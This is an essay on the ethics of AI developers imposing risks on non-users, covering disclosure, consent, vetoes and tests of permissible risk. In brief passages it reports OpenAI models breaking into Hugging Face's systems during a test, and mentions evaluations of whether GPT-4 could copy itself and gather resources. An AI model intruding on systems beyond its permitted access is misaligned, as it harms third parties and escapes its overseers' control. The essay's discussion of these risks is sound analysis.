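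Developers sometimes promise to weigh the benefits and risks for everyone. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Alphabet has committed to going ahead only where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. The rule is sensible, but the company does the weighing and has a financial interest in the result.

Not everyone benefits, either. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that people without AI agents will lose out if agents are much better than people at securing scarce goods such as flats or concert tickets. Benefits to non-users may still help to justify imposing a risk on them, but these benefits would be a substitute for consent.

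### Whether only the attacker imposes the risk

Developers can also deny that they impose the risk. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital has chosen to do so, has usually broken the developer's terms, and is to blame for the result. Few people think a kitchen knife maker has endangered everyone its customers might stab.

But one party's fault does not excuse another's. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. US investigators named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, although she says she was only listening to it. They also found that an automatic braking system, which Uber had disabled, would probably have prevented the crash. The pedestrian had not agreed to the driver's mistake or to Uber's decision to disable the system.

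Many people feel that a deliberate crime, unlike a careless accident, shifts responsibility away from whoever made it easier, and courts have their own rules about when it does. Ethically, a developer's responsibility depends largely on what it could foresee and control. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a British judgment, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which holds that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. They argue that developers of AI agents have duties to everyone their products affect, including a duty to limit the damage that ill-intentioned users can do.

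Recklessness differs from negligence. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who has never had the brakes checked is negligent. Similarly, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing and takes too few precautions is reckless, and one that doesn't test at all is negligent. Fuller disclosure may weaken a developer's defence, because a developer that has published evidence that its model could help an attacker can hardly say later that it could not have foreseen an attack.

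The comparison with knives is fair where a model gives an attacker little help. A murderer who cannot buy one brand of knife will buy another, so the manufacturer adds almost nothing to the danger. But suppose a model raises someone's chance of carrying out an attack from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The model then accounts for 95% of the danger that this person poses. The attacker is still to blame for the attack, but the developer's decision created most of the risk. Developers could defend themselves with the knife comparison more easily in mid-2025, when models did not measurably help the novices whom Hong and colleagues studied to finish their laboratory work. That defence is weaker if newer models give dangerous people significant help.

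The defence fails completely where there is no attacker. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own test, with no malicious user involved.

### What disclosure is good for

Disclosure can still help non-users protect themselves, as it does when the hospital repairs its software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that AI badly needs better ways to tell the many affected parties about vulnerabilities. It also favours testing by outsiders, who outnumber a developer's own staff, are more varied, and have no commercial ties to the company. Some details may have to stay private for a while, because publishing a flaw also helps attackers.

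Disclosure also gives critics evidence they can use. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit of AI systems, after which the makers reduced the errors it had exposed. A company that knows outsiders will see its record has a reason to improve it, even if they cannot refuse the risk.

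These effects depend on the company disclosing the right things. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, which tend to cost the company money, but only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-covered risks. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

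The study matched incidents only by broad type, so even these figures may be generous. It also left out companies that do not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company writing for investors will describe the risks to itself, and a non-user who reads the filing may learn little about the risks to them.

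Disclosure probably matters most when it reaches someone who can make the company act. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure itself. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Officials can therefore act, but the people at risk may never learn of the incident or be able to judge whether the officials responded well.

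## Could non-users consent for themselves?

If users cannot agree to a risk on non-users' behalf, a developer could instead explain a model's dangers to everyone who might suffer from them, and release it only if they agreed. Since the 1980s, writers on engineering have tried to make something like this work for new technologies, land use and nuclear waste, and many have concluded that such cases need something other than consent.

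### From medicine to engineering

Martin and Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, describes engineering as a social experiment. Builders of a familiar type of bridge know roughly what to expect, but some effects of a new technology show up only once people are living with it. Martin and Schinzinger therefore compared those people to the subjects of a medical study and argued that engineers need their informed consent. The comparison suits AI because, as Häggström (2025) observes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, people keep discovering new abilities in the most advanced models for months after release.

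Engineers often cannot identify everyone a project will affect. For such cases, Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute for individual consent (quoted in van de Poel, 2015, *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*). The engineers would have to publish, widely and in plain terms, whatever a rational person would need to know. A group representing people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk would then have to consent on behalf of those the engineers cannot identify.

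Simmons wrote about consent in land-use planning in 1987, and Fotion (1987) responded in *Simmons and the Concept of Consent*. In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) examined Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury highly radioactive waste permanently. The waste would stay dangerous for more than 10,000 years, and government experts had no doubt that the site would leak in that time. About 80% of Nevadans opposed the plan. Shrader-Frechette argued that the people at risk had not given informed consent and that future generations could not give it. She recommended storing the waste above ground for the next century, on terms negotiated with the host community, so that people could monitor and retrieve it.

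Sometimes nobody has the information that consent requires. Officials of the company running a waste site in Maxey Flats, Kentucky, told residents that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Shrader-Frechette reports that less than ten years after the site opened, plutonium had travelled two miles beyond its boundary. A resident who had consented based on the company's estimate would have consented to a very different risk from the real one.

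Even with accurate information, a non-user could consent to a model without consenting to its risks. O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent does not extend to its consequences. Someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, if a non-user welcomed "a model that speeds up drug design", that would not mean they had accepted "a model that could help a stranger design a virus", even if the same ability served both purposes. O'Neill doubts that more detail would help, because people have limited time and can take in only so much.

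These problems make consent harder to obtain but do not rule it out. Volunteers in drug trials also consent to unknown dangers. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) studied the risks of engineered nanomaterials, tiny particles used in products from sunscreen to shoe polish. They see uncertainty as a reason to discuss openly what nobody knows yet. They think consent may be possible where a company deals with a particular buyer or worker, but not where it exposes the public as a whole.

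The same holds for some risks to non-users of AI. A developer that wants to test a model's hacking skills on a hospital's live systems can ask the hospital first. The hospital knows what it is agreeing to, and if it refuses, the developer can leave its systems alone. But the developer cannot ask permission for an intrusion it doesn't foresee, such as the one at Hugging Face, and if a household refuses to accept the risk of an epidemic, the developer has no way to exempt it.

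### The veto problem

Informed consent gives a patient a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a patient with no expertise can overrule many physicians. People accept this power largely because the patient is deciding only about their own body. Hansson objected in 2006 that such a veto does not suit decisions that affect whole groups. If each person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. If they don't, some people must bear a risk they have refused. Hansson thought it wrong to call that informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

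A veto quickly becomes unworkable as the number of people who hold one grows. Suppose a developer needs permission from *n* people, each of whom would agree with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all agree is *p*ⁿ. With 10,000 people and a probability of 0.999, that chance is about 5 in 100,000, and on average ten people refuse. In a country of 300 million, an even chance of unanimous agreement would require each person's chance of refusing to be about one in 430 million.

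People's answers are not really independent, since neighbours talk to each other and trust the same sources. This might make unanimity possible in a village, but it is unlikely to do so in a country. Support for a risky project can also be far below 99.9%, as it was in Nevada. And a veto is worth money, so even someone who barely minds the risk has a reason to refuse until the developer pays.

Majority rule removes the need for everyone to agree, but the ten people out of 10,000 who refused would still face the danger. This resembles a surgeon operating on an unwilling patient because the rest of the ward voted for it, except that the ward has no stake in the operation, whereas the 10,000 share a risk and perhaps a benefit. A vote may therefore be a reasonable way to settle the matter, but the ten who lost it would not have consented.

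Hansson also objected that a request for consent offers people a finished plan to accept or reject, when they may want to help work out the alternatives. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains why this matters more in engineering than in medicine. Patients rarely question whether curing disease is worthwhile, but the public often questions whether it needs a new technology. Some opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, considered 3G a luxury because existing phones could already send messages. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to treatment, so that people can discuss the purpose as well as the risk, but that each individual should have less power over the outcome than a patient has.

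With AI, non-users may care more about which options are considered than about the final yes or no. A developer could release a model to everyone, release it without its most dangerous biological knowledge, or offer that knowledge only to laboratories it has checked. Someone who would reject the first plan might accept the third, but a consent form that asked only about the first would record just a refusal.

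### Whether a limited veto would work

A supporter of the veto could reply that it need not apply to every project. Perhaps people should be able to block something that might kill them, but not a bridge. Varelius defended a version of this view in answer to the veto objection. He argued that individual vetoes are sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that where they are not, a person's power over the decision should depend on how much they have at stake. He found it implausible that you could veto the use of land that meant nothing to you if other people needed it to survive. He also discussed compensating people whose interests a decision damages.

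It is hard to measure a person's stake when the harm is only possible. An epidemic could kill any non-user. If each person's stake is their whole life, all 300 million people in the country have the strongest possible claim, and each of them has a veto again. If the stake shrinks with the probability of death, a one-in-a-million risk gives each person very little power. A patient whose chance of survival would rise by one percentage point with a drug designed using the model would then have 10,000 times as much at stake as a healthy person facing the epidemic.

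Counting the patient's interest seems right, because a veto can also lead to deaths. But once we count stakes this way, we are weighing people's interests and no longer asking for their permission. Somebody has to set the weights, and the developer is a poor choice because it profits from the release. Letting each person judge their own stake is not much better, since anyone could get a veto by claiming that their vital interests were in danger. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) raises the same problem for ethnic groups that share a government. It argues that a veto needs a public justification, so a group's own view of its vital interests is not enough to justify one.

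O'Neill discusses a smaller case, in which one person's genetic test reveals information about a relative. Testing one identical twin also reveals the other's genes, and a young person's positive test for Huntington's disease can show that a parent who still feels well will develop it. The relatives never agreed to learn this. But if they could forbid the test, they would stop the person who wants it from learning about their own health, so refusing permission can also impose on someone, even within a family.

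For the gravest AI risks, some people might want everyone to have a veto because it would stop the project. This position is coherent, but if at least one person in 300 million is sure to refuse, giving everyone a veto amounts to a ban. The case for a ban should rest on how dangerous the model is, and a refusal that was certain in advance adds little to that case.

### Tacit consent

If developers cannot get everyone's explicit agreement, they might try to infer it from what people do. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers this idea for proposals to cool the planet by deliberately altering the climate, which, like advanced AI, could affect everyone on Earth. In one version, people who already accept a technology with a certain level of risk have implicitly accepted others that are equally risky. In another, people's purchases reveal their attitude to risk.

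The best argument for tacit consent is that people's conduct can be more informative than their survey answers. Someone who says no risk is acceptable but drives to work every day evidently accepts some risk for convenience. A regulator could learn from such choices roughly how much people would give up for safety.

However, the inference from driving to AI is weak. The driver chose the journey, benefits from it and could have taken the train. Wong adds that comparing the two risks requires a common scale, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. He also notes that people may apply different values in different parts of life, and warns that the experts making the comparison would in effect be deciding for everyone else.

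Silence is even weaker evidence of consent. O'Neill calls tacit consent "too capacious" because it could count anything people fail to protest against as something they have agreed to. They may not have noticed what was happening, or may have thought that objecting was useless or dangerous. Non-users also have no effective way to refuse. When people do object, no one can claim that they tacitly consented. Shrader-Frechette points out that the government could hardly infer Nevadans' agreement to Yucca Mountain when most of them had openly rejected it.

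### Hypothetical consent

A doctor who finds an unconscious patient bleeding to death will treat them without consent. The patient would surely agree if they could, and most people think this helps to justify the treatment. A developer might similarly argue that it may act as though the public had consented, because reasonable people who understood the facts would accept a tiny risk of an epidemic in return for cures for common diseases.

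The doctor's reasoning is acceptable partly because the patient cannot answer and will die if the doctor waits. Most non-users can answer. If a developer could ask them but guessed instead, it would be ignoring their authority to decide, even if it guessed correctly.

Wong describes a deeper problem, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised in 1975. A hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, so it is unclear why it should bind anyone. If it binds people because reasonable people would agree to fair terms, then the fairness justifies the decision and the imagined consent adds nothing. The developer would do better to argue directly that the benefits are large, the risk is small and everyone shares in both. These may be good reasons, but they concern whether the decision is beneficial and permissible, not whether it is legitimate.

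Anyone who imagines reasonable people consenting must also decide what those people value. Wong notes that geoengineering touches on ideas of a good life and a good society, which reasonable people disagree about, and the same is true of AI. One person may accept less safety for faster medical progress, while another may think no company should hold such power, however low the risk. A developer that imagines everyone agreeing is probably imagining people much like its own staff.

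### Consent through a representative

People often authorise someone else to agree for them. A homeowner can let an agent accept an offer on the house, and the sale is binding because the homeowner appointed the agent and could have dismissed them. Martin and Schinzinger hoped that a group could consent in a similar way for everyone exposed to a new technology. Unlike most people, its members would have time to study the evidence.

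Van de Poel asks whether such a group would have to be unanimous or could decide by majority. Unanimity might be too strict, for the reasons Hansson gave, while a majority decision may no longer be informed consent. Unanimity within the group would also be weak evidence that the public agrees. Suppose 10% of a country's 300 million people oppose a model. A random group of 12 would contain no opponents about 28% of the time, and could then agree unanimously while 30 million people objected. A larger group would be more likely to deadlock because it would be more likely to include an opponent.

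The main difficulty is that most of the people represented never appointed the group. It cannot waive their claims as an agent they had appointed could, unless it already has authority over them, which usually comes from politics. Van de Poel accepts this and replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. He tries to protect minorities by requiring that people can influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Nobody can withdraw from the risk of an epidemic, so the withdrawal requirement cannot be fully met for some of the risks that matter most here, though a developer could come closer to meeting it by keeping the ability to shut a model down.

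*From Clicks to Consensus*, by Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, suggests assemblies that would decide collectively how personal data is used, partly because one person's data can reveal things about others. O'Neill suggests two stages for genetic databases: the public would first approve the system as a whole, and individuals would then consent to particular uses of their own data. Iceland tried this for its national genetic database, although critics objected to how the public stage was run. With AI, users could vote on the rules and then accept a product's terms, but non-users could only vote on the rules.

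In TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green observes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms, but the bystanders it might hit do not. He calls for "societal informed consent" but thinks it wildly impractical to send everyone in the United States a detailed form, so he turns to elected government. New technology may weaken the practical objection. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes a proposal by the political theorist Hélène Landemore for a worldwide consultation run by language models, which could within months produce a first statement of what people want from AI. A large share of humanity would endorse that statement, but not everyone would. Those who disagreed would have had a valuable hearing without having given permission.

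Wong cautions against treating explicit consent as the only real kind. He argues that the preference for it comes from a participatory ideal of democracy, and that people who favour representative government may be satisfied with less. This is a fair warning against thinking a decision is illegitimate merely because some people did not agree to it. But the argument supports elected institutions, and an AI company's directors are not the public's elected representatives.

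### Children and future people

Some non-users, such as young children, could not consent even if a developer managed to ask everyone. Parents could answer for a child, but if they refused, both they and the child would remain exposed, so proxy consent has the same veto problem as direct consent.

Future people cannot consent for themselves, and they have no parents yet to speak for them. An AI model could help someone engineer a virus that circulates for generations, so the decision to release the model could affect people who are not yet born. People alive today are doubtful proxies because their interests may conflict with those of their descendants. Shrader-Frechette (2000) notes in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity* that reducing the risk of nuclear waste to one generation can increase it for another.

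A developer also cannot rely on future people to approve afterwards. Shrader-Frechette argues that later approval cannot replace permission at the time, because otherwise anyone could override a refusal by predicting that the person would change their mind. People who grow up with AI may well be glad of it, but their parents' generation would still have made the decision without them.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that informed consent gives no reason to restrict inherited genetic changes, because appeals to future people's consent are confused. This seems right as far as it goes. Future people cannot consent to a vaccine programme or a ban on AI either, so their inability to consent cannot count only against the riskier choice. What present people owe them has to come from other duties, such as not leaving them a danger they cannot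 control.

### Häggström on frontier AI

Häggström applies the debate to the companies building the most advanced models. Writing in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump the gap in an opening bridge to save five minutes. Unlike the driver, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few if any of the billions of people whose lives Häggström believes such models could endanger.

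Everyone at risk in the taxi seems obviously entitled to a veto. That right is harder to extend to everyone at risk from a model that might endanger the world, and not merely because there are more of them. The family can refuse the jump with almost no inconvenience to anyone, and the driver could let a nervous passenger out first. With the model, nobody can get out, and a refusal would also bind people who want the benefits.

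Häggström sets out Hansson's dilemma and concludes that the medical notion of informed consent is ill-suited to engineering projects that affect a whole society. He does not ask for a universal veto, but he says the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent", partly because AI would transform work and the rest of society even if no catastrophe followed. In his view, such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met.

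A public statement quoted in the forum post *the perpetual technological cage* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The ban could therefore end without everyone's agreement.

Häggström's standard is hard to meet because voters decide few technical questions in such elections, and even well-informed voters would not be unanimous. A minority who understood the danger, voted against it and lost would be as exposed as if nobody had asked them. They might have good reason to respect the result, but they did not consent, so "collective consent" is a misleading name for it. Wong observes that people put at risk by a legitimate decision may still be owed a moral justification for the risk itself.

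## When a risk may be imposed without consent

The veto problem also arises in everyday life. Airlines endanger people who live under flight paths, and a household that burns coal pollutes the air its neighbours breathe. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if such risks required consent, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal.

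The strongest objection to any general requirement of consent is that it would forbid ordinary activities, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun does not fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers no harm, but the player still seems to have violated his rights. This suggests that people have a right against being put at risk. Yet making toast also carries a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If every risk violates a right, and nobody may ever violate a right, then even making toast is forbidden.

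Non-users cannot object to a model merely because it exposes them to some risk, since everyday acts such as making toast also expose other people to some risk. They need to explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone without their consent but not wrong to make toast, and then show that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities is more like Russian roulette.

### Two ways out of the paralysis

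One solution is to set a threshold, so that people have a right against large risks but not against tiny ones. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for risks of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. But any particular figure is hard to defend. Robert Nozick observed that theories of rights set no minimum for harms that are certain, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is unclear how they could set a minimum probability. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that a plausible limit would have to account for benefits. Most people, for example, would tolerate more danger from a speeding ambulance than from a speeding teenager.

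Smith shows that a threshold can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the roulette player picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers in each gun, the sleeper's risk is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but a bystander could still rightly use force to stop the player.

Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a one-in-1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance. With a threshold between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the million risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that someone is harmfully exposed through the river. AI developers also spread a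 small risk over very many people, and a threshold for individual risk would make that look harmless.

McCarthy's own answer is that every risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. For instance, if you suddenly fall ill, you may take a stranger's medicine without permission to save your life. This view fits the river case, because dumping the chemical there infringes a million people's rights. It has trouble with the toast case, because if a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right, that right must be very weak.

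Some defenders of this approach add a duty to compensate people for infringing their rights. But if people had to pay every neighbour for every small risk, the number of payments would bring back the paralysis. If they had to pay only when harm occurred, the roulette player would owe nothing as long as the sleeper was unharmed. Paying after the harm also fails when the victim dies, because the dead cannot be compensated.

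Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable it is. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something unusual must have happened, such as an unnoticed wiring fault. If the revolver kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. This measure distinguishes the two cases, but it is harder to apply to AI. An attack that uses a model requires a malicious user, who might count as an unusual factor. But when millions of people have access, it would be more surprising if none of them were malicious.

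Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to balance everyone's right not to be put at risk without sufficient reason against everyone's right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. This avoids forbidding most ordinary activity, but whether a risk is permissible then depends almost entirely on what counts as a sufficient reason. The main tests of permissible risk give competing answers.

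### Adding up benefits and harms

The simplest test is to choose the option with the highest total expected benefit, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up across everyone affected. This assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and that a probability-weighted average is the right way to deal with uncertainty.

Hansson accepts that averages are a good guide when there are many similar cases. If compulsory seat belts would reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. But nuclear war and other extreme events do not happen often enough to average out.

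Hansson also doubts that gains and losses to different people cancel out. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas means ten expected deaths rather than 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman. Not everyone will agree, but most people would at least want to know whether the repairman had volunteered.

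Häggström applies the arithmetic of expected deaths to AI. If releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be:

10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

That is a large expected loss for a single product, but Häggström does not conclude from this figure alone that the release would be wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them too raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is greater than that, so anyone who took these sums literally would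 again be unable to act.

Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that giving the far future so much weight conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up different people's interests at all.

### Whether each person could reject the risk

Contractualists share those doubts, and compare individuals' claims instead of adding them up. For T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for their own reasons, not because of its combined effect on many people. In an example from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), contractualists would save Ann from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

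Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when the outcome is uncertain. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand and discount each possible harm by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists consider how people can be expected to fare in the end, and give full weight to a harm that somebody is bound to suffer.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the difference with air travel. Suppose 10 million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Ex ante, each has only a tiny complaint, and the passengers' interest in flying outweighs it. Ex post, about ten people will be badly hurt, and each has a stronger complaint than a passenger who has to stay on the ground. The ex post test therefore seems to prohibit air travel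 unless the airlines can compensate the victims well enough.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante test with an example about vaccines, which Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A "safe" vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. A "risky" vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if given the risky vaccine, so the ex post test favours the safe one. But a doctor treating just one child would choose the risky vaccine for that child's sake, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million. Scanlon first took the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

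Rüger objects that the ex ante test makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would disfigure the people in them. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would tell you to save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Rüger counts disfigurement as a small loss compared with death, so every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box. The ex ante test then favours killing whoever is inside, and it is hard to see why opaque glass should make that permissible.

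The objection matters for AI because a developer rarely knows who the victims will be, so each non-user's ex ante complaint can be tiny even if thousands of non-users will die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a choice between saving one named Californian and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from 8 million. The ex ante view seems to favour the Californian, because each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Francis rejects that conclusion, and most people probably would too.

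### Fair exchange and domination

Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. In his view, a fair social system of risk-taking can override the right if it works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, accept some danger from each other's cars in exchange for being able to travel themselves. A factory's owners cannot justify poisoning its neighbours by making the rest of the country richer, because the neighbours must gain too.

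The difficulty is deciding how much the system includes. If it includes all modern technology, almost any risk would be allowed, because nearly everyone gains from technology as a whole. If it includes only one AI model, hardly any risk would be allowed, because some people will gain nothing from that model. A reasonable compromise might be to ask whether the people exposed to AI's risks gain from AI as a whole, but a developer could still justify a very bad release by grouping it with many good ones.

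Under republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, the test is instead whether some people hold unchecked power over others. Douglas and colleagues' worry about domination comes from this tradition. They argue that decision-makers can avoid dominating the people who depend on them by meeting their ethical responsibilities. A company that runs self-driving taxis, for example, must answer to other road users as well as its passengers. Many republicans would also want the people at risk to have some way of controlling the decision, because a master who treats his servants well still has unchecked power over them.

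The republican test covers whether people who impose a risk are accountable to those who bear it, which the other tests can miss. But it can't be used to decide how much risk is too much, since an accountable body could still approve a reckless release. Accountability also seems unnecessary for some small risks. Most people who make toast, for example, never answer to their neighbours for the risk of fire, and that seems acceptable.

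### One release, five answers

The tests give different results in an invented case based on Häggström's figures. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. It saves each of its 2 billion users an hour of work a week and does nothing for the other 6 billion.

Each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying, about the same as from ten car trips, since Francis cites roughly one fatal injury per 10 million trips in the United States. If people have 40 more years to live on average, or about 350,000 hours, each person loses about 21 minutes in expectation, while a user gains 52 hours in the first year alone.

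The expected loss worldwide is about 2.8 billion hours of life, and users save 104 billion hours of work a year. The release therefore passes the test of total expected benefit if an hour of work saved is worth even a small fraction of an hour of life. It also passes the ex ante test, because a non-user's expected loss of 21 minutes is a weaker complaint than the 52 hours a year a user would lose without the release.

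The ex post test gives a stranger result. Endörfer limits its veto to harms that are foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer them. In this case, almost certainly nobody will die, so the veto does not apply. Suppose instead that the model gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, through accidents scattered around the world. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but about 8,000 people will almost certainly die, so the ex post test rules the release out.

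| Test | Tiny chance that everyone dies | About 8,000 scattered deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected benefit | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex post contractualism | Probably permissible | Impermissible |
| Fair exchange | Impermissible unless non-users also gain | Impermissible unless non-users also gain |
| Republican test | Impermissible if the developer decides alone | Impermissible if the developer decides alone |

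It would be odd if a risk became easier to justify because everyone would die together. Francis criticises the most popular ex ante and ex post views for a similar reason. Suppose you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk to New York would save 800 lives on average, but both views favour the Texans. If Francis is right that the New Yorkers should come first, a small chance of a vast disaster counts for more than either view allows.

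### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Some people would accept a much larger risk than one in a million. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, which corresponds to 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. He argues that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström says only that his own is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

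Häggström warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one through 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The releases may not be independent. If the 2% reflects doubt about something all the models share, each safe release is evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk grows more slowly. But newer models are usually more capable, so the risk of each release may rise. And because there are several developers, each could keep its own releases within a 2% limit while the industry as a whole far exceeded it.

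### How driving differs from dangerous capabilities

Driving passes most of these tests more easily than the release of a dangerous model would, partly because the risks are mutual. Most pedestrians also drive, ride in buses or have goods delivered. The risks of flying are less mutual. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to falling debris. Rahul Kumar defends flying in such cases, provided that airlines take due care and victims have a claim to compensation.

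Non-users usually cannot expose an AI developer to any comparable danger. The developer's staff could also die in an epidemic, just as Häggström's taxi driver could die along with the passengers, but that doesn't make the risk a fair exchange.

The odds are also much better known for driving than for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that people rarely know probabilities with certainty outside textbook cases such as dice and coins, but officials have long records of road accidents, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 AI risks, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These estimates are far higher than one in a million, although they are judgements about broad types of risk,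 not measurements of what one release would do, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

A lack of visible harm so far is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Hansson estimates that even the most sensitive studies of human health can miss a one-in-100 increase in a person's lifetime risk of death. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million level that people often propose as acceptable.

Developers have sometimes gone ahead while admitting they were unsure of the risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called for more work on the question, and the test went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was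 needed. Neither decision caused the feared disaster, but that does not show that the people who made them knew enough at the time.

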